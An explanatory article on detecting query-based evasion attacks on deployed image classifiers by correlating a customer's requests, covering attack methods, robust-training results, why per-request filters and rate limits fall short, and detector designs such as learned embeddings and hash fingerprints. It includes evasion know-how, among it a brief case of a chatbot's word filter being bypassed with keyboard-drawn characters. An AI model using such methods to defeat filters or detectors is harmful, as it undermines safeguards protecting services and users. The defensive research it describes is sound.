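# Detecting evasion attacks on deployed classifiers by correlating requests

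## How a deployed classifier is evaded

Request correlation is a defense for deployed machine-learning classifiers. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, labeling a photograph "dog" or "cat", an email spam or not spam, or a program malicious or harmless. An attacker can often get a wrong verdict by changing the input slightly, and many methods for finding the right change send the classifier a long series of very similar trial inputs. A defender who stores past requests and compares new ones with them can notice the series, even when each request looks innocent alone. Researchers call such a detector stateful because it keeps information (a "state") from one request to the next. Which attacks it can catch depends on how they work, particularly on what the attacker needs from the service.

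### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label f(x). For an image, x is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Most classifiers compute a score for every category and return the category with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two categories tie for the highest score. A small change to an input near the boundary can move it across and change its label.

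*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks on machine learning systems by the stage at which they happen. During training, developers fit the model's parameters to labelled examples, and an attacker who tampers with the examples or the parameters commits a poisoning attack. During deployment, also called inference time, the finished model classifies new inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only these inputs and leaves the model alone. Backdoor attacks span both stages, since the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later puts the same trigger into an input. A log of requests does not help against tampering during training, because the damage happens before there are requests to log.

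The changed input that fools the classifier is an adversarial example. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that put forward request histories as a defence against these attacks, give the usual formal definition. Take a natural input x and a measure of distance d. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

- d(x, x′) < ε, and
- f(x′) ≠ f(x).

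The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows. Neither condition refers to what the picture shows. If ε is small enough, a perturbed picture of a dog still shows a dog, so a changed label must be a mistake, assuming the classifier labelled the original correctly. If ε is large, the perturbed picture may show a cat, and the new label may be correct. The budget is therefore used in place of a human judgement that nothing important has changed.

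Researchers often use two distance measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance over all the numbers. A common budget for small images is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which means that every colour value can change at once, each by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255.

The stand-in works less well for other kinds of input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial text has to keep its meaning, and that changed network traffic or program files have to meet the constraints of their formats. In their example, a chatbot correctly censored a forbidden word in plain English but supplied the harmful information when the word was drawn with keyboard characters. The two prompts have the same meaning but are very far apart when the distance is measured in characters.

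### Why small changes are enough

It is not obvious that a change too small to notice should ever move an input across the boundary. The simplest classifier shows how it can. Suppose that there are two categories and that the verdict depends on the sign of a linear score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where d is now the number of inputs and the weights w come from training. Add a small change δᵢ to each input. The score moves by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker gets the largest movement by pushing every input the full distance ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative (or the reverse, to lower the score). Every term then pulls the same way, and the total shift is

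ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The 32-by-32 picture has 3,072 inputs, so with a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. With ε = 0.03, just under 8/255, the score shifts by about 0.92. Each input contributes only about 0.0003 of that on average, but the contributions add up. A change that a person would hardly see can therefore flip the classification of any picture whose score lies within 0.92 of zero. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and if the mean absolute weight stayed the same, the same ε would shift its score by about 45.

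Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.03 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The worst direction is about 55 times as effective as a random one. This is why a classifier can tolerate blurry cameras and compression and still fail against an attacker. The attacker's main task is to find an effective direction, since a change of this size is easy to make.

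Adversarial examples first appeared against linear classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues trace early ones to 2004 work on spam filters, and report that in 2013 two groups independently discovered that gradient methods find them effectively for both linear models and neural networks. A deep neural network is not linear, but over a small enough neighbourhood a linear approximation can be good enough for an attacker. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, credits Goodfellow and colleagues with demonstrating that linear perturbations suffice to fool deep networks. Their method takes a single step along the gradient, a list of numbers showing how strongly, and in which direction, each input affects the model's error. The arithmetic above is probably not the whole explanation. Vassilev and colleagues also mention that models rely on features that predict the label but do not match what people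 perceive, so an attacker can alter those features without a person seeing any difference.

### What the attacker knows and what the service returns

How an attacker finds the direction depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute the gradient directly. In NIST's usage, full knowledge also includes the defences around the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or has data similar to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer uses. White-box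 analysis remains the standard way to test a defence against the worst case.

An attacker who can see only a classifier's answers depends on what those answers contain. Some services return confidence scores, which score-based attacks exploit. If the score for "dog" falls from 0.81 to 0.79 after a small change, the attacker learns that the change helped, and can estimate the gradient from enough such comparisons. Other services return only a label, and almost every small change to a typical picture leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns little from it. Decision-based attacks therefore work near the boundary, where small changes do flip the label. Chen and colleagues describe one version that starts from an image the classifier already puts in the wrong category and moves step by step towards the picture the attacker wants to pass off, keeping the wrong label throughout. Withholding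 scores thus makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Chen and colleagues designed their detector for services that return only labels, which they consider the most realistic case, and they report some evidence that services returning scores may be harder to protect.

Both kinds are query-based attacks, which find the adversarial example from the classifier's answers to many trial requests. These requests resemble one another for two reasons. The search moves in small steps, so each candidate lies close to the last one. The attacker also cannot observe the gradient directly and must estimate it by sampling points around the current candidate, and the estimate is accurate only if those points are close together. Because the search relies on similar requests, an attacker cannot simply eliminate the similarity, although later attackers have found ways to reduce or disguise it.

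A transfer attack avoids the search on the target. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model for the same task, computes an adversarial example on it with full access, and sends the result to the target. This works often enough to matter because separately trained models tend to make related mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that found that different models learn intersecting decision boundaries. In a mixed form of the attack, the attacker trains the substitute on the target's outputs. This requires requests to the target, but they serve to map the classifier's general behaviour and need not resemble one another as the steps of a search do.

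For the defender, these differences come down to where the search takes place.

| What the attacker has | Where the search takes place | What the service can log |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | On the attacker's own machine | The finished adversarial example |
| Answers with confidence scores | On the service | A series of closely similar requests |
| Answers with a bare label | On the service | A series of closely similar requests, many of them near the boundary |
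| A substitute model built without the target | On the attacker's own machine | The finished adversarial example |
| A substitute model trained on the target's answers | Partly on each | The requests used for training, then the finished example |

Only the attacks in the second and third rows reliably produce the pattern that request correlation looks for. Chen and colleagues state that a monitor of request sequences cannot, by definition, detect an attack that makes no trial requests, and that it cannot observe computations an attacker runs offline. A company can therefore log an attacker's requests if the classifier runs on a remote server behind an account system, but installing it on a customer's phone gives the attacker unlimited private trials and, for anyone able to extract the model, full access to it.

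### How far robust training has got

If developers could train classifiers that small changes did not fool, nobody would need to watch the requests. The main attempt is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

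minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct label. In practice the developer runs an attack on the current model at each training step, adds the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels, and updates the parameters. That makes training expensive. It also ties the result to one budget and one measure of distance.

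In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models on unaltered images with that of ordinary models. The adversarially trained models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack. The table gives the most robust model on each of the leaderboard's four tracks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32-by-32 images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

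| Track and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

This is real progress, since an ordinary network generally has close to no accuracy left under attacks of this strength. But the best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, even though the changes are small enough that a person can easily recognise the images. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. Average accuracy also makes a defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker can usually choose which input to start from. If an attacker tries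 ten randomly chosen images, and the classifier has a 75.28% chance of withstanding the attack on each, it has about a 6% chance of withstanding all ten.

Robust models are also less accurate on honest traffic, which makes up most of what a service receives. The best CIFAR-10 model in the first row is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, and the best ImageNet model is 12.2 points behind. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel matched each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary model of the same architecture, the average gap was 8.5 points, which is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to the training itself. On the CIFAR tracks he often had to use a related architecture instead, so those figures are rougher. More recently, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports better robustness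 from an addition to adversarially trained networks, along with a modest loss of clean accuracy that it calls "a common trade-off in adversarial training".

A robustness figure also means little without the perturbation budget used to measure it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack ranged from about 47% down to 11% across four perturbation sizes. Real attackers are not bound by the evaluation's budget. An attacker who fails at 8/255 can try 16/255 and see whether anyone notices.

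Unlike adversarial training, which is supported by test results, two other families of defence offer proofs of robustness. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most likely verdict. This guarantees that the label holds within some ℓ2 distance, though typically for only some of the inputs. Formal verification applies mathematical proof techniques to the network itself. According to Vassilev and colleagues, smoothing also reduces accuracy, while verification needs a lot of computation and does not scale well. They consider it an open problem to design models that resist evasion and keep their accuracy. They also warn that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested only against weak attacks, which stronger attacks then broke. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, got past 13 defences by designing attacks to fit each one. The warning applies to every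 defence, including stateful ones.

### The classifier as one part of a system

All these figures describe a classifier by itself, facing an attacker who can make unlimited free attempts. A deployed classifier usually sits behind accounts, rate limits and payment details, and a person or another program acts on its verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier work assumed a defence must judge one example at a time, whereas a company that runs a remote service can remember what a customer sent before and close the account. Instead of robust accuracy, they measure how many times the detector catches the attacker before the attack succeeds. The attacker loses an account with each detection, and opening another costs money if it requires a valid credit card or phone number. A classifier can therefore do well on this measure even if many adversarial examples exist for it, as long as finding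 one is expensive.

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that most defences are supported only by experience. They still see value in imperfect measures such as testing before deployment, which can close off many lines of attack and so make an attack take more effort than a would-be attacker is able or willing to make. But they suggest that organisations may need measures beyond such testing, and they expect AI security to require ordinary cybersecurity practice alongside defences built for machine learning.

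Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that combined several models and passed the inputs it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. None appeared to come from the mathematical searches that dominate the research literature; the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. A robustness score at ℓ∞ 8/255 is very weak evidence of how a model will handle a cropped logo. In this case, the samples reached a person because of the rule for routing uncertain inputs, which is part of the system around the models.

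Request correlation cannot detect someone who blurs a logo and sends it once, because there is no series of trials to find. The same is true of someone who wears a wig to pass a face-recognition check. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey did this to get forged driver's licences verified in an unemployment fraud. A request history helps only against attackers who learn from the classifier's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore combined theirs with a form of adversarial training aimed at transfer attacks, rather than offering it as a replacement for robust training. The training was meant to handle examples prepared elsewhere, and the history was meant to handle examples that an attacker tries to work out on the service itself.

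## Why a filter that sees one request at a time misses the attack

The simplest protection a company can put in front of a classifier is a single-request filter, which checks each request without considering earlier ones. Many upload scanners and language model prompt filters work this way. Such a filter needs no storage and returns a result immediately, but it performs badly against query-based attacks, mostly because of how those attacks search.

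### Two ways of searching

An attacker who receives confidence scores can look for the direction in which the score changes. Such attackers usually track the gap between the highest and second-highest scores (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*). Some attacks compare many slightly different versions of a picture and average the results to estimate the gradient. Others try one change at a time and keep it only if it narrows the gap.

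The versions have to be close together because a slope is a local property. Photographs of two different dogs also get different scores, but the gap reflects everything that differs between them, so the attacker learns almost nothing about how to alter either one. The attacker also needs many versions, because each comparison estimates the slope in only one direction, and a 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 independent directions. A rough estimate is often good enough, so an attack can succeed with fewer requests, but it still takes hundreds.

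An attacker who receives only labels follows the decision boundary, finding its slope by checking which side nearby points fall on. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes having only labels as the main difficulty of such attacks.

In both families, most requests are small variations on the picture the attacker has reached so far. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that HopSkipJumpAttack, a well-known label-only attack, uses about 96% of its requests to estimate a direction and only about 4% to locate the boundary.

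Attackers send many near-copies because they need to measure slopes, and an attacker who finds a way to measure them with more varied pictures can send fewer. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a detector that compares compact records of images, argues that avoiding near-copies altogether is close to impossible. The finished adversarial example must lie within the perturbation budget ε of the original, and any two pictures within ε of the original are within 2ε of each other, so an attacker who refines candidates inside the budget must send similar pictures. This argument is weaker than it first looks, because the budget applies only to the finished example and the attacker can send trial requests that lie far outside it.

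### What the search leaves in the log

Li and colleagues ran five attacks against several image classifiers. Each attack started from a test image (100 images for CIFAR-10, 50 for ImageNet) and had to make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they stopped any attack that reached 100,000 requests. The table gives the median number of requests needed to complete an attack.

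| Attack | What the attacker reads | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 760 | 3,066 |
| NES, query-limited version | Scores | 1,961 | 10,213 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | 957 | 12,625 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 2,076 | 69,509 |
| NES, label-only version | Labels | 6,447 | Fewer than half finished |

Most of the attacks still running at 100,000 requests had not finished by 200,000 or 300,000. Small images can also be hard to attack. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, only HopSkipJumpAttack finished at least half the time, with a median of 7,948 requests.

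These counts are probably high for attackers who will accept any wrong label. Park and colleagues tested six attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, allowed each 5,000 requests, and counted any misclassification as a success. Five succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the sixth, the Boundary Attack, about half the time. The NIST taxonomy puts the typical figure for recent techniques below 1,000 requests. An attack can therefore take anywhere from a few hundred requests to tens of thousands, depending on the task and the attacker's goal.

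The requests also lie close together. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that the average ℓ2 distance between consecutive attack images was 20 to 380 times smaller than the average across 2,000 random pairs of benign images. Random pairs make an easy comparison, because real customers send bursts of nearly identical photographs, frames from one video, and the same file twice after a slow upload. The measurement doesn't show how attack requests compare with the most repetitive honest traffic, which matters more for false alarms.

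### Why the filter has so little to go on

Suppose a customer uploads a photograph of a dog with faint compression noise, and an attacker uploads the same photograph with equally faint noise of another kind. The filter has to accept the first and reject the second, although both are very close to the same legitimate picture. Many searches are even harder to stop. If a score-based attacker starts from a correctly labelled picture and wants any wrong label, the classifier labels every trial picture correctly until the search succeeds, so by definition the earlier trials are not adversarial examples. A perfect detector of adversarial examples would let them all through and could stop the attack only at the last request.

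The evidence of an attack is in how the requests relate to each other. A deterministic single-request filter is a function g(x) of the input alone, so it returns the same result for x whether the sender has sent nothing else or has already sent 900 other versions of the same dog photo. If the filter flags x, it also flags an honest customer who sends x once.

Park and colleagues found a telling example of such a relation. They take three consecutive requests, compute the change from the first to the second and from the second to the third, and measure the angle between the two changes. Say the attacker is sampling around a picture x and sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is random noise. The two changes are then u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors of this kind are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length. The only term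 that survives in the product of the two changes is −‖u₂‖², and each change has length √2 × ‖u₂‖, so the cosine of the angle is

−‖u₂‖² / (√2 ‖u₂‖ × √2 ‖u₂‖) = −1/2.

In the measurements, HopSkipJumpAttack produced values concentrated at −0.5, and also some at 1 and −1. An NES attack produced a strong peak at about −0.71, while benign requests gave widely scattered values. This value is undefined for a single request, so a filter that sees one request at a time can't use it, however well trained.

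The filter's verdicts also help the attacker. If the service refuses flagged requests, the classifier and filter together behave like a classifier with one extra label, "rejected". An attacker who can follow the boundary between "dog" and "cat" can, in principle, follow the boundary between "accepted" and "rejected" the same way. Adding memory does not remove this weakness, because stateful detectors also leak information through their refusals. But with a single-request filter, the attacker can send as many trial requests as the search needs without making later ones more likely to be flagged.

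### The record of single-input detectors

Researchers have tried for about a decade to build detectors that recognise an adversarial example from that input alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors from seven papers. Six were significantly less effective than believed even against attackers who did not know a detector was present. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

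Two of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested show how results on an easy dataset can mislead. Both used networks trained to recognise adversarial examples as a separate category. On MNIST digits, both detected about 98% of the adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of them. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant wrongly flagging 40% of legitimate images. When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker full knowledge, the attack on the digit classifiers always succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector. To attack one of the two, they combined the classifier and detector into a single function with an extra category and treated it as an ordinary classifier.

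This could have been a run of bad designs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to think that the trouble goes deeper. He proves that anyone who has a detector that is robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. The construction is short:

- Take a perturbed input x̂ that lies within ε/2 of some natural picture x. If the detector accepts x̂, return the label it gives.
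- If the detector rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always finds something, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and a robust detector accepts natural pictures. Whatever it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and within that distance the detector either rejects an input or labels it correctly, so the returned label is correct. This exhaustive search takes far too much computation to run in practice, so the proof doesn't provide a practical way to build a robust classifier.

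A detector's claimed robustness implies a classifier that is equally robust at half the distance, so published claims can be checked against the best known classifiers. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best classifier of the time managed about 30% at that distance. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art, though none of the papers had mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of them had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

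The implied classifier may be less implausible than it seems, because the proof allows it unlimited computation. Tramèr accepts that the proof leaves this open, but he argues that robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. The theorem also allows detectors to handle about twice the perturbation that a classifier can. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees are consistent with this. At the time, the best certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

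The theorem covers detectors that take one input and return one verdict. The proof does not apply to a stateful detector, because its verdict also depends on earlier requests and it can succeed by flagging any part of the series.

Newer detectors improve on the early ones but still miss many attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors with full knowledge of how each computes its score, and 97% to 100% of the adversarial examples got through. Their own design adds a second network to check the classifier's answer, and they train this network on examples built to fool it. At a false alarm rate just over 5%, the design let through 51% to 58% of attacks within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 21% to 30% of them. Under an ℓ2 attack that the training had not covered, about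 95% got through on two of the three datasets and 38% on the third.

The ablation, which removed parts of the design one at a time, is perhaps more informative than the headline result. Without the training on hard examples, the share of attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Nearly all of the protection came from adversarially training a second network, as one would expect if detecting adversarial examples is much the same problem as classifying them.

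All of these tests assume an attacker who can use the detector's parameters, which a customer of a remote service cannot do, so the figures are a worst case. They still have some practical relevance, because Carlini and Wagner also attacked detectors without using their parameters. They trained a substitute in the same way on other data, then transferred the adversarial inputs they had built against it.

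### What repeated tries do to a good filter

Suppose, generously, that a filter stops 99% of attempts. Here an attempt means a finished candidate that would fool the classifier if it got past the filter. If the attempts are independent, the filter stops all n of them with probability 0.99ⁿ, so at least one gets through with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
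| 1 | 1% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 459 | 99% |

Making the filter ten times as strict forces the attacker to make more attempts, but the attack still succeeds. If the filter catches 99.9% of attempts, the attacker needs 4,603 of them for a 99% chance of getting one through. That is a lot of work by hand but not for a program, since label-only attacks on ImageNet already take more than 12,000 requests.

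The formula assumes that attempts are independent. This assumption fails in several ways, some of which favour the attacker and some the defender. Many filters are deterministic, so an attacker who sends the same picture 459 times gets the same verdict 459 times and has in effect made one attempt. Small variations on one picture also tend to get the same verdict. In the extreme case, 1% of attack pictures always pass, along with all their variations, and the other 99% never do. The filter still stops 99% of attempts on average, but an attacker who keeps retrying one picture has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding. To match the figures in the table, the attacker has to start from many different pictures, which is easy if any forbidden image will do and harder if they need a particular one.

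The formula assumes that the 300th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who adjusts each attempt to the previous verdicts should improve along the way. For the same reason, it would be wrong to put the request counts from the attack logs into the formula. The 957 requests in a median HopSkipJumpAttack are steps in one search, where each answer guides the next request. Park and colleagues found that this search succeeded in 99.5% of cases on CIFAR-10.

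A defender might add randomness to disrupt the attacker's learning. But if the filter's verdicts are random, each resend of the same picture is an independent attempt, and the formula applies in full. Adding noise to the classifier's scores has a similar drawback because, as Javeri and colleagues point out, attackers can average the noise away or send more requests. Averaging k noisy answers to the same picture cuts the typical error by a factor of √k, so reducing the noise to a tenth takes 100 times as many requests. The noise slows the attack, and if the attacker averages by resending pictures, a request history could easily catch the exact duplicates.

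Javeri and colleagues propose a deterministic alternative that shifts the returned scores to point the attacker in the wrong direction. In their experiments, this makes score-based attacks harder. But it deliberately leaves the top label unchanged, so an attacker who ignores the scores and follows the labels gets the same answers as before.

### Why a rate limit is not enough

Limiting the number of requests per account can slow an attack, but an attacker can finish sooner by using more accounts. If each account can send r requests per day, an attacker who needs N requests and controls a accounts finishes in about N / (a × r) days. With a limit of 1,000, the median HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10, which needs 957 requests, fits into a single day on one account. The median Boundary Attack on ImageNet needs 69,509 requests, which takes 70 days on one account or one day on 70 accounts.

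Li and colleagues cite measurement studies that found Sybil accounts, which are large numbers of accounts controlled by one attacker, to be common in online attacks. The researchers assume that the attacker has many accounts and network addresses and switches to another whenever the service bans one. Under that assumption, a rate limit on each account mostly determines how many accounts the attacker has to buy. The researchers do not test rate limits, so the figures above are only calculations.

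Tightening the limit soon hurts honest customers. At 100 requests a day, the 957-request attack takes ten days on one account, but someone sorting 300 holiday photographs has to wait until the third day to finish. Attackers would find it harder to get around a service-wide limit by using extra accounts, but it would delay every customer.

A rate limit also doesn't show the company who is attacking. It counts requests regardless of their content, so it treats a customer who sends 1,000 different photographs the same as an attacker who sends 1,000 versions of one dog photograph. An attacker who stays below the limit never triggers it. To tell the attacker from the customer, the company has to compare the pictures with one another.

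## Choosing how to compare a new request with earlier ones

A comparison should treat two versions of one dog photograph as close and photographs of two different dogs as far apart. A detector that reduced every picture to its average brightness would match all versions of the dog photograph, but it would also match thousands of unrelated pictures. At the other extreme, a detector could compute an ordinary checksum of each file, which changes completely when one pixel changes. Both honest customers and attackers would almost never trigger that detector, except by sending the same file twice. Published designs fall between these extremes.

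### The common pipeline

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe stateful detectors as variations on one pipeline. For each new request x, the service does the following:

1. It turns x into a representation h(x), such as a short list of numbers or a set of hash values. The function h is called the feature extractor.
2. It searches the request history for the stored representations most similar to h(x), and adds h(x) to the history.
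3. It computes a similarity score, usually a distance d between h(x) and its nearest stored neighbours.
4. It compares the score with a threshold τ. A request that is too similar to an earlier one is a "collision".
5. If there is a collision, it refuses the request or closes the account. Otherwise it passes x to the classifier and returns the answer.

The simplest rule flags x when

min over all stored z of d(h(x), h(z)) < τ.

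Under this rule, the first version of the dog photograph passes because the history contains nothing like it, but every later version has a close neighbour there.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that stateful defenses differ mainly in their feature extractors. This choice matters because no later step can recover a similarity between requests that the extractor has discarded. According to the paper's abstract, designers usually hand-pick extractors and thresholds that work well in tests, and the formal limits of the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms are poorly understood.

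### Learned embeddings

The obvious measure is the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between two pictures' pixel values. It works well enough against an attacker who makes no effort to hide. Chen and colleagues found that in an NES attack with default settings, a picture's mean distance to its 50 nearest trial points was 0.032. A pixel-distance detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate flags anything below about 5.07, so it would catch this attack.

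The trouble is that pixel distance also rises sharply when a picture changes in ways that hardly affect what it shows. Suppose someone brightens a 32-by-32 colour picture by adding 0.05 to each of its 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance from the original is then

0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77,

which is about 87 times the spacing in the NES attack. A small rotation or shift can also have a dramatic effect, because most pixels then line up with different ones. Pixel distance has a second drawback, which is that the service must keep a full copy of every picture. That takes up space and puts customers' privacy at risk.

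Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to measure similarity. Their similarity encoder maps each picture to 256 numbers, called an embedding, and the detector computes the ℓ2 distance between embeddings. They began with a small network that could already classify CIFAR-10 pictures, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, and trained it further on pairs of pictures. In a positive pair, the second picture is an altered copy of the first: rotated, shifted, cropped, brightened, or changed in one of several other ways. In a negative pair, the two pictures are unrelated. The training minimises a contrastive loss,

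L = ‖e_i − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²),

where e_i and e_p are the embeddings of a positive pair, e_j and e_n are those of a negative pair, and m is a margin. The first term penalises the encoder for placing two versions of a picture far apart. The second penalises it for placing unrelated pictures closer together than m. With the chosen margin of √10, a negative pair at distance 2 adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss. A negative pair at distance 4 adds nothing, since 16 already exceeds 10. Without this cut-off, the encoder could keep lowering the loss by pushing distant pictures even further apart.

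When a request arrives, the detector finds its 50 nearest neighbours in the same account's history and raises an alarm if their mean distance is below a threshold, which Feng and colleagues give as 1.44. Using the mean lets the detector tolerate an occasional repeat. For example, if a customer uploads the same photograph twice, the second upload has one neighbour at distance 0. If the other 49 are each at distance 3, the mean is 49 × 3 / 50 = 2.94, so there is no alarm. A request from an attacker's search usually has dozens of very close neighbours, which pull the mean below the threshold.

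Setting k, the number of neighbours, to 50 is a compromise. Chen and colleagues held the false alarm rate at 0.1% and measured how the threshold changed with k. A higher threshold is better for the defender because an attacker then has to spread the trial pictures further apart to avoid an alarm. The threshold rose steeply until k reached about 50 and only slightly after that. A larger k also takes more computation and delays the first possible alarm, because the detector needs k earlier requests to compare with.

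They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that use only the classifier's output labels. In each run, the attacker had to make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to a randomly chosen picture, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attacker did not try to avoid detection in either attack.

| Attack | Mean number of requests | Mean number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only version | 325,200 | 6,377 |
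| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks eventually succeeded in every run, because the experiment counted alarms without stopping the attacker. On a live service, the attacker would lose an account with each alarm.

The detection counts mostly reflect the length of the attacks rather than the detector's sensitivity. After each alarm, the detector clears its buffer and has to collect 50 requests before it can compare another one. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) notes that this design limits the detector to one alarm every k + 1 requests, which is one in 51 here. The maximum is therefore about 6,376 alarms for the attack with 325,200 requests and 289 for the one with 14,720. The detector came close to both limits, which is a strong result against these two attacks, but counts so near the maximum can't show how much margin it had.

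The request counts are also about 50 times (NES) and 7 times (Boundary Attack) the medians that Li and colleagues later measured on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues reported means and ran the Boundary Attack with an ℓ∞ budget instead of its usual ℓ2. Attack settings probably matter too. The number of accounts needed in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker would need against another service.

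Chen and colleagues compared the encoder with plain pixel distance while the attacker altered each picture before sending it. When the alterations moved pictures by about 2.32 in pixel distance, the two detectors did about equally well (264 detections for the encoder and 263 for pixel distance with brightness changes). At 5.10, just above the pixel threshold, the encoder produced 481 detections for brightness changes and pixel distance produced 60. The encoder also produced more detections for changes in scale (504 against 88) and contrast (375 against 85). The test favoured the encoder because it had been trained on the same kinds of alteration.

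The encoder also has drawbacks. A company needs to train one for each kind of data. The design has been built only for small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which Li and colleagues attribute to the complexity of that training. Search time also grows with the number of stored requests. Because the encoder is a neural network, an attacker with a copy could look for pictures that it wrongly places far apart, so Chen and colleagues keep it secret.

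### Hash fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, needs no training. It borrows from methods for finding plagiarised source code, spam and similar files, which look for fragments that two documents share. In images, a tiny change in a pixel value gives a different fragment, so Blacklight rounds the values first.

The detector builds a fingerprint in four steps:

1. It quantises the picture, meaning that it replaces each value with the number of the interval that contains it. The default interval is 50 wide. If the intervals start at 0 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, 112 and 115 both become 2.
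2. It writes the values in one long row and slides a window along it, one position at a time.
3. It computes a secure hash of the contents of each window, combined with a secret random number called a salt. The same contents always give the same hash, but different contents give hashes with no visible relation to each other.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50.

A new request counts as part of an attack if more than 25 of its 50 hashes also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier request.

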